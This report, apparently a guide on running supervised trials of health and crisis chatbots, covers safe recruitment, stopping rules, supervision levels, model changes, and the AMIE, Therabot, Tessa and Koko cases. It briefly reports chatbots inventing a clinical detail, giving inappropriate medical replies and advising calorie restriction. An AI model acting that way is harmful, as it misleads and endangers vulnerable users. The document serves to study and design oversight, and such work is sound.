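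The team should count how many people it invites, how many decline or prove ineligible, and how many drop out. Suppose the charity invites 200 past users, 60 of whom have written about violence at home. Half of the other 140 join, but only 12 of the 60 do. People who have written about violence then make up 30% of those invited but only about 15% of those taking part. Without these counts, the team might conclude that such users are uncommon, when most of them did not want to use the assistant or did not feel safe doing so. Their reasons, if they are willing to give them, may be among the trial's most useful findings.

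Keeping a demographic log could expose participants to being identified. Some researchers whose work Bellini and colleagues reviewed protected participants by collecting no demographic data, which would make subgroup results impossible. A reasonable compromise is to record only the differences the team has chosen to study, in broad bands, and to store them separately from names and conversations. The published report should not describe a group of three people in enough detail for a partner or neighbour to recognise one of them.

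### Contact that doesn't expose anyone

Inviting people to take part in a trial can itself put them at risk. WHO cites research from an HIV-prevention trial in which calls from a health centre, or visits there without a partner's approval, led to threats and violence against women.

Most published studies offer little help with avoiding this. Of the 196 papers that Bellini and colleagues reviewed, 53 reported no safety practices, and only 32 clearly described what the researchers did, who did it and why. Some teams may have taken precautions without reporting them. WHO's guidance on domestic violence, developed for a study of 24,000 women in ten countries, is more detailed. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, says most research institutions and donors have since adopted it. The guidance is based on researchers' experience, not on experiments that compared ways of contacting people.

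Under the 2001 guidance, researchers describe the study to the household and community in general terms, such as a study of women's health. The interviewer tells the woman exactly what the study is about once they are alone. The charity might call its trial the Messaging Study, and explain the AI and its risks only after confirming that the person can talk privately. This protects participants from others without misleading them about what they are joining.

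The first private conversation should settle how to make contact again:

- Ask who else uses or checks the phone, and which hours are safe.
- Agree a phrase that shows the right person is answering and can speak freely.
- Give staff a script for when someone else picks up. They ask for a better time to call, and if pressed they give a harmless explanation agreed in advance.
- Keep the subject of the trial out of anything that could appear on a locked screen.

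WHO also suggests preparing a short questionnaire on a less sensitive subject, so that the interviewer can switch to it if anyone, including a child, walks in. The charity could give participants a word that makes the assistant start discussing sleep. This new function would have to pass laboratory tests before anyone relied on it.

Violent partners sometimes accompany women to antenatal clinics, and WHO notes that a partner may be there as the interpreter. The team should therefore supply its own interpreters and never screen people in a waiting room.

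Other precautions are needed to protect participants from employers and authorities. The team should not contact participants through a work email address or phone number. A court may be able to order researchers to hand over what participants told them, which could be disastrous for someone whose immigration status is uncertain. The surest protection is not to hold the information, so the charity could accept false names and delete contact details as soon as follow-up ends.

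Researchers may also have a legal duty to report some disclosures, such as those of child abuse. WHO describes a South African case in which researchers had to break confidentiality after an interviewee disclosed details of a child's murder while a second child might still be at risk. Participants should know about any such duty before they start to talk, even though some will then say less.

### Distress and referral

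A distress protocol tells staff what to do if a participant becomes upset. WHO reproduces a clear example from the SARAH Project at the University of Melbourne, which worked with children of women experiencing domestic violence. The researcher tells the participant that the research has stopped, gives brief support as a counsellor, and refers them for further help if needed. The researcher and participant then discuss whether the participant will continue now, continue another day or leave the study. If the research resumes, the researcher tells the participant.

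Telling participants about a handover matters even more when a machine is involved. On the charity's line, a counsellor who takes over from the assistant should say that a person is now writing, and the assistant should stay off until the participant agrees to have it back. Staff should follow the same steps if someone becomes upset during a recruitment call, even though that person has not yet joined a study.

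The charity also needs places to refer participants for help. Under the 2001 guidance, researchers meet local services beforehand and agree what each can provide. They offer the resulting list to every participant, whether or not she has mentioned violence, so that having it doesn't reveal that she has. The list should be small enough to hide or include enough other services to look ordinary. The charity has to check that services on the list can help in all five languages. If there is no shelter or counsellor for speakers of one language, the charity should arrange temporary support before recruiting those speakers.

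For longer trials, WHO recommends renewing contact with these services regularly, for example every three months. It also suggests asking participants from time to time whether they feel more safe, less safe or about the same. A participant who feels less safe may have been harmed by the trial even if every reply from the assistant was good.

### Fair payment

Payment should cover a participant's time and costs. If it is too low, only people who can afford to volunteer will join, but too high a payment may lead someone to hide a risk that would exclude them. Arean told the FDA's committee that incentives help keep people engaged but carry risks in remote trials. According to WHO, unusually high enrolment in one group can be a sign that people feel unable to refuse. The team should therefore check for unusually high enrolment as well as shortfalls.

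The charity should pay everyone the same rate for their time, however risky their situation. As with its test writers, it should pay in full even if someone ends a session early. In the Taiwanese study, participants received about $15 towards travel for completing the final questionnaires. Even a small payment gives people who are upset a reason to stay if it depends on finishing.

The form of payment can also expose a participant. A bank transfer appears on a statement, and a partner may read the email that contains a voucher. Participants should be able to choose a transfer, a voucher, cash, or payment at a later date, and the payer's name should reveal nothing about the trial.

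### Who took part in the AMIE clinic study

Google's first test of AMIE with real patients, in a Boston primary care clinic, shows how defensible choices can narrow a sample. Brodeur and colleagues invited people with an urgent appointment to describe their problem to AMIE beforehand.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Urgent visits scheduled during the study | 1,452 |
| Patients who agreed by phone | 140 |
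| Patients who completed the consent form | 120 |
| Sessions begun | 114 |
| Sessions completed | 100 |
| Patients who also attended their appointment | 98 |

Fourteen sessions failed after they had begun. Seven involved technical problems for the patient or departures from the protocol, five were system failures, and two ended because the patient met an exclusion criterion. By far the largest drop came before consent, which was given fewer than once for every ten visits. That drop can include people who did not qualify, could not be reached by staff or declined. A team should count these groups separately because each needs a different remedy: wider entry rules, better contact or more trust.

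To take part, patients had to be at least 18, already registered with the clinic and its online portal, and recorded as having English as their main language. They could have only one main complaint, which could not be an emergency. They also needed a computer or another device besides a phone, because a doctor supervised each session through a video call in which the patient shared their screen. This safety measure excluded people who had only a phone.

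The researchers can stop excluding patients with mental health complaints once rehearsals have covered those complaints. They also excluded pregnant patients because of restrictions from their ethics board. Excluding all pregnant patients is harder to justify for long, since they also need urgent appointments and will presumably use such a system once it is available. A reasonable way to include them would be to rehearse pregnancy cases first, then enroll a small group under an obstetrician's supervision.

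The participants were younger than the clinic's patients. Fifty-one per cent were under 50, whereas people over 60 made more than half of all urgent visits during the study. Brodeur and colleagues think the need for a computer probably contributed. Supervisors noticed that older patients often needed longer sessions, partly because they typed slowly and partly because of their long lists of medicines and complicated histories. The trial therefore had fewer of the patients who would have been most difficult for AMIE.

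Recruitment was slower than expected, so halfway through the researchers raised the payment per session from $25 to $50. The higher amount seems fair for a session that also involved a consent form, surveys and a video call, and it is unlikely to have pressured many people into taking part. But a higher payment doesn't help someone who has no computer, so lending computers or offering a supervised one at the clinic might have done more to bring in older patients. A team that changes the payment midway should compare the people who joined before and after the change.

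Screening missed the two patients who were excluded during their chats because their concerns did not match the complaint on record. Staff could have caught some of these cases by asking each patient, just before the session, what they hoped to talk about. No question will catch every case, so supervisors still have to be ready for the problems that the trial excludes.

In sex and ethnicity, the participants resembled the clinic's patients fairly closely. Women made up 68% of participants and 74% of all urgent visits, and the figures for White patients were 49% and 52%. But matching the clinic's proportions can still leave very few people in a small group. Eight per cent of the 98 participants, or about eight people, were Hispanic or Latino. No supervisor had to stop a session, so the number of failures among these eight, by that measure, was zero. The 95% upper bound is

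1 − 0.05^(1/8) = 0.31

The result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 31% among Hispanic or Latino patients. The upper bound is 45% for the roughly five Asian participants and 11% for the roughly 25 Black participants. It is 3% for all 98 participants together, but that figure mainly describes the larger groups. All eight Hispanic or Latino participants had English recorded as their main language, so the trial provides no evidence about patients who prefer to describe their symptoms in Spanish.

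At a share of 8%, the researchers would have needed about 360 participants to include 29 Hispanic or Latino patients. Reserving 29 places would have been much cheaper. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced that the next study will be a larger randomised trial, with patients from across the United States and a wider range of conditions. It did not mention other languages or phones, and if the entry rules stay the same, the larger trial will still leave out the same people.

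## Running the first supervised trial with affected users

A feasibility trial tests whether affected users can use the system safely. These users can be harmed at this stage, so someone must be able to intervene, and the team must write down beforehand when that person should intervene.

### The first participants and the safety pause

The first few participants should take part one at a time, with enough time between sessions for staff to review each one before the next. In a 2006 drug trial in London, six men received a new antibody within little more than an hour of each other, and all six ended up in intensive care. AI systems rarely cause harm that quickly, but a fault that harms the first participant will usually still be present for the second.

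The team then holds a safety pause, a planned halt in recruitment while it reviews the data from these participants. The team should pause even if every session seemed to go well, because some faults show up only when someone reads all the transcripts together.

Brodeur and colleagues followed this pattern in the AMIE clinic study. They began with ten patients and five of the clinic's doctors. They then paused recruiting until hospital staff had read all the data, including every transcript, to check that the supervision was working. The staff found no reason to change the protocol, and the trial continued to 100 completed conversations.

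After ten sessions without a problem, the true problem rate could still be up to 26%, so a team that pauses this early learns little about the safety of the AI. It can learn a lot about whether the trial's own arrangements are working. In the AMIE study, for example, the clinic's doctors were supposed to read each transcript before the appointment, but in 27% of the surveys they returned, they had not had a chance to. A team could check for that sort of failure after ten patients instead of discovering it at the end.

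The charity might start with two participants in each of its five languages. During the pause, it would check:

- whether the counsellor saw every message without delay
- whether two other counsellors, reading the same transcripts, would have stepped in at the same points
- whether anything worrying happened that no rule covered
- whether participants had understood that they were writing to a machine.

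### Stopping a session

A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, that ends a session or halts the whole trial. Seven specialists in internal medicine took turns supervising AMIE's sessions. The supervisor followed each chat on the patient's shared screen, with their own camera and microphone off. Their training told them to interrupt in any of four situations:

1. They were immediately concerned that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
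2. The conversation with the AI caused the patient significant distress.
3. They saw a potential for clinical harm.
4. The patient asked to stop.

Brodeur and colleagues kept these criteria broad to cover problems nobody had predicted, but two supervisors may therefore disagree about what counts as potential harm. Practising on the same rehearsal transcripts would reduce such disagreements.

A supervisor watching live sees a bad reply when the participant does, so they can prevent only what follows. This was tolerable in Boston, where the patient would speak to the supervisor within minutes and see another doctor within five days. But a single cruel reply could harm a suicidal person before the supervisor can step in. The charity should therefore begin by having a counsellor approve each reply before the assistant sends it, and change to live watching only after the safety pause.

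The charity also needs two rules that the AMIE study did not list. The counsellor should take over if someone else seems to be holding the phone, and the assistant should stop replying if the counsellor's connection fails. Supervisors must be able to stop a session without asking permission, and the charity should not count an unnecessary stop against them. Otherwise they will hesitate when they are unsure.

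### Stopping the trial

Rules for the whole trial should account for how few crises it will include. If each of the charity's 145 participants writes once, and 2% of conversations involve a crisis, there will be about three. An assistant that misses 1% of crises would have only a 3% chance of missing one or more of them. A single miss would therefore be good evidence that the laboratory result doesn't apply to real users. The charity should then halt the trial and investigate, even if the counsellor caught the miss and nobody was hurt.

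Milder faults, such as a confusing reply that the counsellor has to explain, call for a looser rule. For example, the charity could halt the trial if counsellors have to step in during three or more of the first ten sessions. If the true rate of such sessions is 10%, this rule will halt the trial needlessly about 7% of the time, but if the rate is 40%, it will halt the trial 83% of the time. Calculating these chances beforehand shows the team whether its rule can catch the faults it cares about.

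In riskier trials, a data and safety monitoring board applies the rules. The board is a small group of clinicians and statisticians with no stake in the result, who examine the safety data while the trial is running and can recommend a halt. A trial of an app that helps patients list their medicines could probably manage with one independent doctor. The charity needs a board, because a missed crisis could lead to a death. The board should hear about any serious harm within a day and read the transcript itself, since a developer's summary may leave out what went wrong.

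### Debriefing and later follow-up

After each AMIE chat, the supervisor turned the camera back on, answered the patient's questions and corrected any mistakes the system had made. Such a debrief protects participants from errors too small to justify interrupting the chat.

The debrief also affects the results. Patients rated AMIE only after it, so their ratings may partly reflect the conversation with the doctor. A team can avoid this by asking patients two or three short questions between the session and the debrief, provided nothing urgent needs correcting.

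Some harm becomes apparent only after the conversation. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that a doctor rated one AMIE conversation "somewhat harmful" because its list of possible diagnoses included cancer, which made the patient anxious. No supervisor had stopped that conversation. Other cases may have gone unreported, because only 44 of the 98 patients had a doctor who both read the transcript and returned the survey.

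Eight weeks after each appointment, three physicians reviewed the patient's records, including test results and specialists' notes, to establish the final diagnosis. The records also showed that two patients who had missed their appointments saw a doctor later and came to no harm from the delay. This kind of review is a good way to find wrong diagnoses, but it may miss a patient's anxiety, so the team should also contact participants.

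The length of follow-up should depend on how long the harm in question takes to appear. Eight weeks is enough for most infections but may be too short for a slow-growing cancer. The charity has no medical records to search, so it could call participants the next day and again after a month, using the safe contact arrangements it agreed with them during recruitment.

### What AMIE's supervisors found

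Supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations, but the true stop rate could still be just under 3%. At that rate, supervisors would stop about 43 conversations across all the urgent visits scheduled at the clinic during the study.

The preprint describes three milder interventions, in which supervisors commented during or just after a chat. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming.

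The peer-reviewed version appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026 (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). News coverage of that version gives a higher count. Hits Radio reported that the chatbot made something up in one conversation and that clinical information was added in five. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the total at "as many as six", presumably because the categories may overlap.

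Different definitions could explain the difference between the two counts. The misdated operation fits the description of the invented statement, and the two comments about emergencies fit the description of added information. The *Lancet* count would then include about three smaller additions that the preprint left out. This is an inference from the numbers, but a change of definition is more likely than new events, since both versions describe the same patients. The choice of definition matters for planning because the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 8% with three interventions in 100 conversations and about 12% with six.

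The supervisors never stopped AMIE, but this does not show that it would be safe without them. Two of the three comments in the preprint concerned emergencies, and nobody would have made them in an unsupervised service. Supervisors also knew they could correct a mistake in the debrief, which gave them a reason not to interrupt. Patients knew that a doctor was watching, and Brodeur and colleagues suspect that this discouraged them from challenging the system, for instance with things they had read online. Such challenges can make a language model's answers less safe.

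The trial's entry rules also selected patients at lower risk than those a public service would see. Because the trial screened out emergencies, AMIE never had to send a real patient to an emergency department. According to Hits Radio, the researchers state in *The Lancet* that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use" for diagnosis, triage or management.

### AMIE's diagnoses and the missing control group

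AMIE listed up to seven possible diagnoses for each patient. Its first choice matched the final diagnosis in 55 of 98 cases (56%). The final diagnosis was among the first three in 73 cases (75%) and somewhere on the list in 88 (90%). The researchers counted suggestions very close to the final diagnosis as matches.

These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 of the cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement. Many of the clinicians had read AMIE's list before seeing the patient. If a doctor adopted one of AMIE's suggestions for a minor illness that then cleared up, the suggestion would count as correct even if it was wrong. Accuracy was somewhat higher in the 52 cases than in the 46 with a confirming test, although the difference was not statistically significant.

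The researchers also compared AMIE with the clinic's own clinicians. Panels of three physicians rated both sets of diagnoses and treatment plans without being told which was which. Their ratings did not differ significantly on the quality of the diagnoses, or on whether the plans were appropriate and safe, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

AMIE had only the chat, while the clinicians could examine the patient, read the medical record and see AMIE's transcript, so the study compared AMIE with clinicians who had its help. The blinding was also imperfect. Raters offered a guess about the source in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right (59% of all cases). Finding no significant difference among 98 patients also does not show that AMIE and the clinicians were equally good.

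Nobody treating the patients saw AMIE's treatment plans, which the system stored for the raters. The researchers in effect ran a silent trial of the treatment advice inside a live trial of the conversation. This part of the design is worth copying because it lets a team collect evidence about a riskier function while participants use only the safer one.

The study does not show whether AMIE improved care, because it had no control group of patients who saw a doctor without using AMIE first. In 75% of the 44 surveys, doctors said AMIE had helped them prepare. In 57%, they said it had definitely or probably changed what they did, but those changes could have been for better or worse.

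A randomised trial can measure such effects directly. The review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* describes a Chinese trial, with 2,138 participants, of PreA, a chatbot that takes patients' histories before they see a specialist. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it. The patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so it saved doctors time but took up more of the patients' time overall. AMIE's first trial was designed to find out whether a larger one would be safe to run, so it couldn't reasonably be expected to produce results like these.

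### The Therabot trial

Therabot is a mental health chatbot from Dartmouth College in the United States. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the project, described its development to the FDA's advisory committee on AI therapy. According to the FDA's summary, the team's first models, trained on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, gave unsafe or ineffective replies. Experts then wrote a new set of training conversations by hand, based on cognitive behavioural therapy.

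Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues published a randomised trial of the finished Therabot system in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. Half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list.

Among people who used Therabot, symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating disorders. On a 27-point depression questionnaire, scores fell over four weeks by 6.1 points among Therabot users and by 2.6 points among people on the waiting list. The 3.5-point difference is a better estimate of the benefit than the 51%, though it may still be too high because a waiting list is a weak comparison.

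Participants in the Therabot trial could write at any hour for weeks, so a doctor could not sit through every session, as one had in Boston. Software checked for signs of a crisis and offered ways to get help, while staff read every message in near real time and assessed participants' risk when necessary. Staff contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply from Therabot, such as medical advice.

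That makes 28 interventions among 106 users, or about one for every four people. AMIE's supervisors made at most six among 98. The figures show how much work the supervisors of a mental health chatbot should expect, but they don't show that Therabot was more dangerous than AMIE, because Therabot's users had psychiatric symptoms and used it for much longer. In the 13 corrections, the participant had already read the bad reply when staff responded.

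### What to report

DECIDE-AI, the guideline by Vasey and colleagues for reporting small first trials, has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Much of it concerns things that a conventional medical paper would leave out:

- who was meant to use the system, for which patients, and at what point in their care
- how the team chose and trained the users
- the version, the inputs it needed and how it displayed its output
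- how often people used the system as intended, and how often they followed its advice
- every change to the system during the trial, with the reason
- how the team defined and looked for errors, how many it found, and what they led to
- how easy the system was to use, and whether users improved with practice.

The item on errors would have helped most with AMIE. If the preprint had defined "intervention" and listed every case, readers would not have to work out whether there were three or six. The preprint does well on other points. It reports the failed sessions, the doctors who never saw a transcript, and that the researchers changed the underlying model halfway through.

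DECIDE-AI appeared in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, and was written mainly for systems that advise clinicians. Newer guidelines cover language models. TRIPOD-LLM, which Brodeur and colleagues used, deals mostly with how researchers develop and test a model. CHART, published in 2025, covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. Neither replaces DECIDE-AI for a first live trial, because they cover in less detail how a system fits into daily work.

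A team testing a chatbot should use DECIDE-AI together with one of the newer guidelines. It should also report how many conversations each supervisor watched, how quickly they could step in, and what they did each time they stepped in. Without these details, another hospital can't tell whether it could run the system as safely.

### How supervisors fail

Supervision is usually weakest when the system works well, because someone who watches hundreds of uneventful sessions will find it hard to stay alert for the one where they need to step in. AMIE's supervisors said they mostly just observed once a chat had begun. They probably stayed alert, because each watched only about 15 sessions, spread over several months. An ordinary service could not provide so many doctors for so few patients.

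In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. American investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent such inattention. Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one a few months before the crash.

Giving supervisors too much work is as dangerous as giving them too little. At the FDA meeting, Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said that clinicians often ignore frequent alerts. A committee member asked how to stop companies from using too few staff to meet a human oversight requirement. Chase Chick, who runs a company whose app brings in licensed counsellors, replied that the rules should require enough licensed professionals for the number of users and hold them accountable if they fall short. Holding the professionals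 accountable seems unfair if the company decides how many to hire, so a trial protocol should cap the number of conversations per supervisor. Once supervisors reach that cap, new users should go to a volunteer.

Supervisors can also fail in a subtler way, by coming to trust the assistant too much. After seeing it handle 50 conversations well, a supervisor may read the next one less critically or assume there is a good reason for an odd reply. AMIE's supervisors warned that doctors might settle on the system's diagnosis too early, and supervisors could do the same.

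The charity can measure these failures. It can add invented transcripts with serious faults to those that counsellors review after the event, since no real user is waiting for an answer. If a counsellor catches all 29 planted faults, their true miss rate is probably below 10%. A second counsellor can reread a random sample, and the charity can compare how many problems counsellors find in the first and last hours of a shift. If they find fewer at the end, shifts are too long.

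### Withdrawing supervision by steps

Constant supervision is too expensive to continue indefinitely. A team can reduce it in steps, but each step lengthens the time before a person notices a fault.

| Supervision | What people read | Harm that can occur before anyone notices | Evidence needed to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live watching | Every message as it appears | One bad reply | Results of the earlier stages and the safety pause |
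| Review within hours | Every conversation, later the same day | A whole bad conversation and what the user does next | Few interventions, none of which could not have waited |
| Sampled review | A random share of conversations | The same fault, repeated for weeks | Full review finds serious faults below a fixed limit |
| Alerts only | Conversations that software flags | Any fault the software doesn't recognise | The alerts caught the problems that people found by reading everything |

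Existing services fall at different points on this scale. Brodeur and colleagues mention Mo, a chatbot from the French company Alan, for which a physician must rate each reply within 15 minutes. That is close to live watching, but one doctor can cover several conversations.

Before replacing live watching with review within hours, the team should ask of each intervention what would have happened if it had come six hours later. Correcting AMIE's misdated operation could have waited, but the question about a possible emergency could not, even though the patient turned out to be safe. The number of conversations matters too. If counsellors watch 145 and never need to act at once, the true rate could still be 2%, or 2,000 people a year on a line with 100,000 conversations. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take 2,995 such conversations. The charity should therefore continue live watching well beyond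 its first trial.

Sampled review saves a lot of work but finds rare faults slowly. Suppose the assistant gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 500, or about four a week, and counsellors read a random 10% of conversations. The assistant would have to make this mistake 29 times before the counsellors had a 95% chance of reading at least one example, which would take seven or eight weeks. Reading a larger share of conversations in the smaller languages, or of those that end abruptly, would find faults sooner if they are more common there.

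Alerts need the most evidence because they can fail together with the system they are supposed to check. If the assistant misses a hint about suicide, it won't raise an alert either. The charity should use separate software to look for missed crises, preferably built on a different model, and run it silently while counsellors are still reading everything. The counsellors can then compare the problems they found with the ones the software flagged. Even a perfect match may not be enough evidence. If such software had flagged all 28 of the problems that led Therabot's staff to intervene, it could still miss up to 10% of problems like these. Laboratory tests with hundreds of crises would have to supply the rest of the evidence.

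The charity can reduce supervision for some participants before others. It could review a sample of conversations with adults asking about opening hours or sleep, and keep a counsellor watching anyone who has previously attempted suicide. Participants should know which arrangement applies to them, because someone who believes a counsellor is reading may wait for help that isn't coming. The plan should state which faults would bring back the previous level of supervision, and enough counsellors should be available to provide it the same day.

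## When the system changes or a stage is skipped

A team can reduce supervision safely only while the system stays the same. If the charity's assistant handles 299 test crises without a miss and the developers then replace the model behind it, nobody has measured the new version's miss rate.

Showing that the new version behaves like the old one takes hundreds of crisis conversations, just as the original test did. Suppose the charity runs both versions on 3,000 stored conversations and they raise exactly the same alerts. Only about 60 of those conversations involve a crisis, so the two versions could still differ on up to 4.9% of crises.

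Small changes also add up. If each update raises the miss rate by a tenth, too little for anyone to notice, the rate will have tripled after 12 updates. The charity should therefore test every version against both the original criterion and the previous version.

### AMIE's change of model

Halfway through the AMIE clinic study, after 50 conversations, the system became slow because the research computers lacked capacity. Brodeur and colleagues replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reduced the delays. They expected only a minimal loss of quality.

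That expectation was reasonable, but it means the safety results cover two versions. None of the 100 conversations was stopped, so the upper bound on the stop rate is 3%, but for either version alone, with 50 conversations, the bound is 5.8%. The safety pause came after the first ten patients, so staff had reviewed only conversations with the earlier model.

Comparing the two halves of the study afterwards could not show whether the change mattered. With about 49 patients in each half, the difference in how often AMIE's first diagnosis was right would have to be at least about 20 percentage points to be statistically significant. The researchers also raised the payment midway, so the patients in the two halves may have differed too.

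Before the 51st patient, a team in this position should repeat the tests that the new model could fail:

- Run the new model through the laboratory tests. AMIE's developers had already used simulated patients to refine it, so much of this work could be automated.
- Replay the first 50 conversations one message at a time, and have a doctor read the replies that differ in substance.
- Hold a few sessions with actors, including some whose symptoms turn into an emergency.
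- Tell the ethics committee, then hold a second safety pause after the first ten patients.

The team could keep its recruitment methods and supervision arrangements because the new model does not affect them. In Boston, a doctor watched every conversation, so an untested model was much less dangerous there than it would be in an unsupervised service.

### Choosing which tests to repeat

When the system changes, a workable rule is for the team to classify the change, rerun the laboratory tests, and return to the earliest stage whose result the change could overturn. The laboratory tests are worth rerunning even for small changes, because they need few resources and a new instruction that fixes one reply from a language model can spoil another.

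| Change to the charity's assistant | What it could overturn | Next stage after the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| New servers, same model | Whether alerts arrive in time at busy hours | Silent trial |
| New layout for the alert screen | Whether counsellors notice alerts | Rehearsal with counsellors |
| Lower threshold for raising an alert | The number of false alarms, and counsellors' trust | Rehearsal, with the alert rate estimated from stored silent-trial records |
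| New underlying model | Nearly everything the assistant does | Rehearsal and silent trial, then live use with a new safety pause |
| A sixth language | Nothing, because no earlier result covers it | Every stage, starting with new laboratory cases |

Sometimes only part of a stage needs repeating. A new alert screen requires sessions with counsellors, but not more people to play users in distress.

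The independent panel should classify the change, since a developer has an incentive to call it minor. If a dangerous fault appears in live use, the charity should restore the last version that passed or hand conversations to volunteers, rather than rush out an untested repair.

### Locking a version

Locking a version means nobody can change any part of the system without the team's agreement. The lock has to cover everything the team froze for laboratory testing, not only the model. A locked version also keeps its known faults, and suppliers eventually withdraw old models, so the charity's contract should require notice of any change and access to the new model while the old one is still running.

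In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency wants to know how manufacturers could detect and respond to a supplier's updates, such as through contracts or technical controls. The FDA also made clear that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device and cannot rely on an evaluation of the general-purpose model inside it. By the same reasoning, the charity would still need to run its own tests even if the supplier's test scores were excellent.

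If a supplier won't promise notice of changes, the charity can run its 50 fixed conversations every day and look for unusual differences. This may reveal a change, but only after the new version has begun answering users.

### Change control plans

American device makers may need new permission from the FDA for a significant change. Under guidance the FDA issued in August 2025, a manufacturer with an authorised predetermined change control plan can make the updates the plan covers without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The plan describes the intended modifications, explains how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The first plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress had authorised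 them.

Such a plan works like progression criteria for future versions. The charity's plan might allow the developers to retrain the assistant on newly discovered spellings in its five languages. Each new version would have to miss no more than one of 473 unseen crises in each language and keep false alarms below 5%. If a new version failed, the old one would stay in service. The plan would not cover adding a language or admitting teenagers.

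Plans suit changes that can be assessed in laboratory tests. They are less suitable for changes that might affect how people react, because no automatic test can show whether users will confide in an assistant with a different manner. They are also hard to write for a supplier's next model, which is difficult to describe in advance. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is considering a range of approaches for such changes, from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to authorisation before release. The FDA's discussion paper is not guidance and changes no rules.

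### Whether drift can be left to monitoring

Drift is a change in a system's performance over time. It can be caused by updates or by changes in the users or their surroundings. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's quality rules require new checks after release when the design changes, but generative AI can drift without any distinct change.

In its paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. This monitoring might include regular retesting and having clinicians review samples of the output. Lenz adds that the agency has suggested similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them.

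Speakers at the FDA's 2025 meeting on AI therapy disagreed about how to evaluate systems that change. Abrams said that reviewers must examine drift before authorisation, and that the agency too often approves products first and looks for problems later. Zuckerman thought it nearly impossible to evaluate constantly changing systems, especially with the FDA's limited resources. Jacobson wanted developers to test continuously while the FDA audits how they do it. Celi and Hilel, both from MIT, would require companies to give independent researchers an interface for testing their models. MedTech Dive reports that in a separate consultation on monitoring AI devices, patients asked for stronger reporting while device companies opposed new requirements.

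Abrams is right about updates, because the team can test them before users get them. Suppose an update raises the assistant's miss rate from 0.1% to 1%. At 2,000 crises a year, it would take 299 crises, or nearly eight weeks, to reach a 95% chance that the assistant had missed at least one. By then it would have missed three people on average, whereas a laboratory could run 299 crises in an afternoon.

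Testing before release can't cover changes that haven't happened yet, such as a new slang term for an overdose. Monitoring has to detect those changes, so reviewers should check before release that the monitoring works. They could feed it output from a deliberately weakened version of the system and measure how long it takes to raise an alarm.

There is little evidence to support relying on monitoring. El Arab and colleagues found only 18 studies of clinical AI after development, and few of those monitored a system in live use. Most of the evidence from live use came from radiology and from rich countries. Monitoring was more useful when an alarm led to a defined correction.

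### Tessa

Tessa, a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders, guided users through a fixed programme using replies its developers had written in advance. In a randomised trial published in 2022, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues tested it with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. After six months, concern about weight and shape had fallen slightly more among the women offered Tessa than among those on a waiting list.

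The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa on its website. In May 2023, shortly before NEDA closed its human helpline, the activist Sharon Maxwell reported that Tessa had advised her to count calories and lose one to two pounds a week. Such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA withdrew Tessa within days.

Cass, the company that ran Tessa, told NPR that in 2022 it had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, and that its contract with NEDA covered the change. NEDA's chief executive said that Cass had never told NEDA about the feature and that NEDA would not have approved it. NEDA also denied that Tessa was replacing the helpline, although staff who were losing their jobs saw it that way.

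A laboratory test of the new feature would almost certainly have caught the fault, because ordinary questions about losing weight were enough to trigger it. The test could have required that Tessa never recommend restricting food. But if NEDA's account is correct, it had no reason to order a test, so the missing safeguard was a locked version of the program or a duty to give notice of changes. The users probably also differed from those in the trial, which studied women at risk of an eating disorder. A website about eating disorders also attracts people who already have one, so even the scripted program needed further testing with that group.

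### Koko

Koko is an online service where people describe their troubles and other users reply with support. In January 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that about 4,000 people had received messages written with the help of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Users could have the model draft their replies. Morris wrote that recipients rated these messages higher than purely human ones, and that response times had halved. Koko withdrew the feature anyway because, he wrote, simulated empathy felt "weird" and "empty".

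His first posts led many readers to think that recipients had learned only afterwards that a machine was involved. Critics called it an experiment on people in distress without informed consent. Morris replied that the feature was opt-in, that everyone knew about it while it was running, and that he considered it exempt from the consent rules. But choosing to use a feature is different from agreeing to take part in research, and people still dispute how well recipients, as opposed to senders, understood the feature.

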